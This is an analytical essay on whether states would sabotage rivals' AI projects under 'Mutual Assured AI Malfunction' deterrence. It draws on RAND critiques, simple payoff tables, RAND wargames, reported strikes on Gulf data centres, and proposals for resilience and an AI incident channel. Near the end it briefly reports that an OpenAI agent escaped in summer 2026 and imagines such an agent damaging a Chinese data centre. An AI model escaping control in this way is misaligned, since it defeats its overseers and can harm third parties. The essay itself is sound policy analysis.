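Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation the AI powers are in. This claim is hard to test. American companies have kept building bigger data centres and better models, and China is not publicly known to have threatened to sabotage them. Chinese leaders may think that no American project is dangerous enough yet, or they may not be thinking in terms of MAIM.

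### Would a rival know when to act?

MAIM requires a rival to see how the leader's project is progressing, recognise when it becomes dangerous, disable it, and keep the resulting conflict from becoming worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, assesses the idea. Michael Mazarr, who also led the RAND study of what deters aggression, restates the commentary's objections to all four requirements in a later essay.

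Satellite photos of a data centre don't show what the models inside can do. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the three critics doubt intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying, and say one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in the office chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

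Better security would make the spying harder. For example, the anti-theft measures that Anthropic paused to improve would also make it harder for China to confirm that the company was not attempting anything dangerous.

Recognising the threshold may be harder still. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. The best candidate for a threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

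A foreign government might struggle to tell when this had started. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, gave two different answers in November 2026 about its threshold for automated research, though it based them on different evidence. An outside intelligence agency will probably do worse.

A rival government would also have little time to respond. If research were moving ten times as fast as usual, a government that took three months to detect a project, confirm the evidence and agree on a response would face a project that had made what would normally be 30 months of progress. The RAND critics argue that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. If so, the threat of attack gives a leader that thinks it is close to superintelligence a reason to hide its work and hurry, which could mean cutting safety corners.

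### Could a rival stop the project without starting a war?

The RAND critics say that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues have fewer targets in mind, since a bid for superintelligence might depend on one enormous supercomputer. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

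The effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the project is. Suppose a rival can destroy three sites before the leader reacts. A project housed at one site stops, while one spread evenly over ten keeps 70 per cent of its chips. If halving a developer's compute shortens its lead by a little over three months, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, losing 30 per cent would shorten it by less than two.

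Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Stuxnet destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and had far more within a few years. A leader that is seven months ahead and loses three months to sabotage is still four months ahead. To erase the lead, the rival has to strike again, against engineers who are now looking for sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, so an attacker could pass off sabotage as an ordinary failure. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames its disappointing model on a bug has no reason to give up. To deter anyone, a state would have to make its readiness to sabotage known, and a leader in AI that knew about it might blame a foreign government for a real bug. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's readiness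 must be common knowledge, and recommend that states explain in advance which actions would lead to which responses. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

The RAND critics think all this would leave two nuclear powers watching each other's laboratories with near-paranoia, each ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Israel faced a simpler problem when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, because there was one target at a known location and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

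### Is MAIM like nuclear deterrence?

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence because it works only if a first strike succeeds. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after being attacked, so striking first achieved nothing and deterrence was stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw their analogy from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences against each other's missiles. They similarly want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, because a state that could protect its project could safely bid for dominance. The treaty is a good precedent for keeping both sides vulnerable, but it preserved each side's ability to retaliate against an attack, whereas MAIM would preserve the ability to attack a project because of what it might later make possible. A government would therefore have to forecast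 whether a training run will lead to its subjugation, which is harder than telling whether nuclear weapons have hit its cities, as it usually can.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states that want the benefits of better AI to accept inspections in exchange for safety from sabotage. On that view, the threats are a way to reach an agreement, and the standoff need not last. Mazarr objects that the states might go to war before they agree.

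Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also want states to give up the race, but they would rely mainly on cooperation. They start from the standard argument for racing, which gives a state the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

The state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. So both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this analysis for three reasons. Racing raises the chance of disasters that would hurt the winner too, including preventive war. The winner may be less able to dominate others than enthusiasts suppose. Finally, whether a rival races depends partly on what the state does.

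They accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, and their table can show how. Its numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but suppose we take them literally. If a state that raced alone would be sabotaged with probability $q$, and would then get nothing, racing alone would be worth $4(1-q)$. That is less than 3 when $q$ is above 25 per cent, so a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. But if it expected its rival to race, it would still prefer to race and get 2. The threat of sabotage therefore makes mutual restraint possible but not certain, and the states would still need a way to convince each other that they were holding back.

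*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), similarly finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which beliefs would make an attack more likely?

Burdette and Demelash consider when a state might attack over AGI at all. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four factors in their framework:

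- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well an attack or other preventive action would work
- what it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

The last factor includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without ever going to war. Pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It rises further if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to build AGI to stay ahead. A similar closing window drove Japan to attack in 1941, but a government worried about AGI would have to guess both when the shift would come and how large it would be. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to take a desperate risk.

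The framework also suggests why the two authors think war is unlikely. A leader would have to expect a decisive and permanent loss of power to a hostile rival, believe that force would prevent it, and believe that attacking would not start a general war as bad as that loss. Doubt about any of these is a reason to wait. For example, if each of the four factors had a 30 per cent chance of favouring an attack, and they were independent, the chance of all four favouring one would be less than 1 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because a leader who thinks AGI will be decisive may also be readier to believe that a rival will abuse it. The true chance could therefore be several times higher and still be low.

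RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, but may also discourage them from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Clark thinks advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may also make an attack more likely. But leaders kept ignorant would be unprepared for the technology and might panic when they learned about it. The framework suggests that advisers should be as careful about claims of a permanent first-mover advantage as about claims of danger, because exaggerating either could help cause a war.

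Mazarr thinks the way superintelligence actually develops would calm leaders down. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to arrive because people must still test discoveries and manufacture goods. No single moment would then give one state control over the rest. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model.

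Both beliefs could change. News like Anthropic's announcement about automated research might make a government think the gradual contest was over. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act as MAIM predicts.

### Attacking to protect a monopoly

MAIM focuses on a laggard that attacks before the leader succeeds, but Burdette and Demelash think a leader protecting its own monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack. Their framework offers some likely reasons. A laggard that attacks early has to guess whether AGI is near, what it will do and where the crucial machines are. A state that already has AGI knows much more about its value, and may be able to use it to find and disable a rival's project more easily and with less fear of retaliation.

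IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how this might happen. The first group to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development, and then build an economic and eventually a military advantage. Quiet interference might be enough at first, without any bombing, and the leader could justify it to itself as preventing a reckless laggard from causing a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader has much the same motive for deploying early.

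The nearest historical precedent counts against the prediction, because the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union. But destroying the Soviet programme would have meant a war against the largest army in Europe, and American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. If AGI made an attack easy and deniable, the American decision in 1949 would be a poor guide.

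The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions. Its summary differs mainly in comparing the likelihood of preventive attacks, whereas the working paper compared the likelihood of preventive wars. The broader term is more useful for AI because a state might wreck a data centre without intending to fight a war. For the same reason, a low probability of war is weak evidence of how often states might try covert sabotage.

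This finding weakens the claim that a lead deters attack, because a laggard that expects the leader to sabotage it later has one more reason to act first. Even a leader that would never sabotage a laggard would find it hard to prove that in advance.

### What happened in RAND's exercises

RAND has run exercises in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders work through crises of this kind. According to RAND, the exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where senior American officials decide what to recommend to the president. When RAND researcher Girven described the programme, it had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Participants had spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in them, which implies 13 or 14 people per session.

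*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked the government for support. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion.

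The players had to decide how much to believe both claims, and they disagreed about what would follow if the claims were true. Those who thought AGI would give the first state a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI development but could make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

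These results fit Burdette and Demelash's framework. The scenario puts the United States in roughly the position they find more worrying, with a possible monopoly and a rival trying to end it. But countering China's progress can mean many things short of an attack, such as tighter chip controls.

In an older game, players usually form four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that teams playing governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time.

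Exercises like these can show which arguments persuade people and what information they ask for. RAND's players, for example, wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage. But the exercises cannot show how often real governments would attack. Girven describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction. A two-hour meeting with no lives at stake may also make people bolder or more careful than they would be in office. RAND's players advised only the American president, so we learn little from them about how Chinese leaders would reason.

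The six runs also don't prove that belief in a first-mover advantage causes people to favour aggression. Someone who already distrusted China might have adopted that belief because it supported the response they wanted. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect the advantage to last ten years, and the other half six months. If the groups told ten years chose riskier responses, the belief would probably be responsible.

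### Attacks on real data centres

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks reportedly damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that such buildings are hard to protect, especially since Iran's military is much weaker than China's.

Iran's attack on the data centres is poor evidence that states will start wars over AI, because the war had already begun and the centres belonged to a company from an enemy country. Iran was also attacking sites in neighbouring states that have no nuclear weapons, whereas a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, or an American strike on one in Inner Mongolia, would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers suggest that such a strike need not bring nuclear retaliation, but China or the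 United States, attacking in peacetime, would have much more to lose than Ukraine did.

### Making a lead less provocative

Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI whoever gets there first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Karl Mueller was also one of the three critics of MAIM. The strategy has two parts: making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. For the first part, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* suggests dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

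Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about hardening, warning that even a rumour of fortified data centres could convince a rival that the leader was about to make its bid for dominance. The earlier inequality for a rival's decision to attack illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a lagging rival would gain 20 from a successful attack and lose 60 from a failed one, with an even chance of losing another 50 to retaliation.

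| What the leader does | Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of attacking | Value of not attacking | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −45 | −60 | Attack |
| Hardens its data centres | 20% | −69 | −60 | Wait |
| Hardens them, and the laggard expects a bid for dominance | 20% | −69 | −75 | Attack |
| Leaves them exposed, but makes a promise of restraint that the laggard believes | 50% | −45 | −40 | Wait |

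The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that hardening prevents an attack only if it does more to discourage the laggard than to frighten it. A laggard that sees the leader starting to disperse its chips may decide to strike before the work is finished, as Egypt might have done if Israel had visibly begun a programme to defeat its missiles. Gradual dispersal that began long before anyone was close to AGI would be less alarming. Companies may disperse some of their chips anyway, because they need to put data centres wherever they can get electricity.

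The second part of the Rideout strategy could reassure the trailing state as well as protect the leader. A state that expects to survive a rival's AGI with its independence intact has less reason to stop the rival from building it. The United States would therefore benefit if China were also confident it could retaliate against an AI-assisted attack. During the Cold War, each superpower eventually accepted the other's missile submarines, though both kept looking for ways to detect them. American politicians would probably struggle to defend leaving a Chinese capability alone for the sake of stability.

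Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds promises to resilience. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and gather as much intelligence as it could about Chinese progress.

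Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A pledge not to attack may also fail when it is most needed, because it is harder to keep when an attack would achieve more. A laggard would learn more from how the leader uses the advantages it already has. For example, a leader that found flaws in its rival's power grid and reported them would be giving up a real means of attack, though it would find it much harder to prove that it wasn't keeping other flaws secret.

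His plan also includes more spying, which could be mistaken for the first step in sabotage. Engineers who discover that a rival has broken into their laboratory's network may not be able to tell whether it wants to learn what their models can do or to sabotage them. Agreed inspections would avoid this problem and would also help under MAIM, so both camps have reason to support them.

A more modest step came in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported. The channel could help with accidents. If an American AI agent escaped, as OpenAI's had that summer, and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might reasonably suspect sabotage, and Washington would want to explain quickly what had happened. Chinese officials might not believe the explanation, so the channel would work better if the Americans could share records that Chinese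 engineers could check. But such a channel can't remove a laggard's fear of domination, because it doesn't limit what either country builds.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, served a similar purpose. In June 1967, during Israel's war with Egypt, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from carriers in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, before Moscow could conclude that the United States was joining the war.
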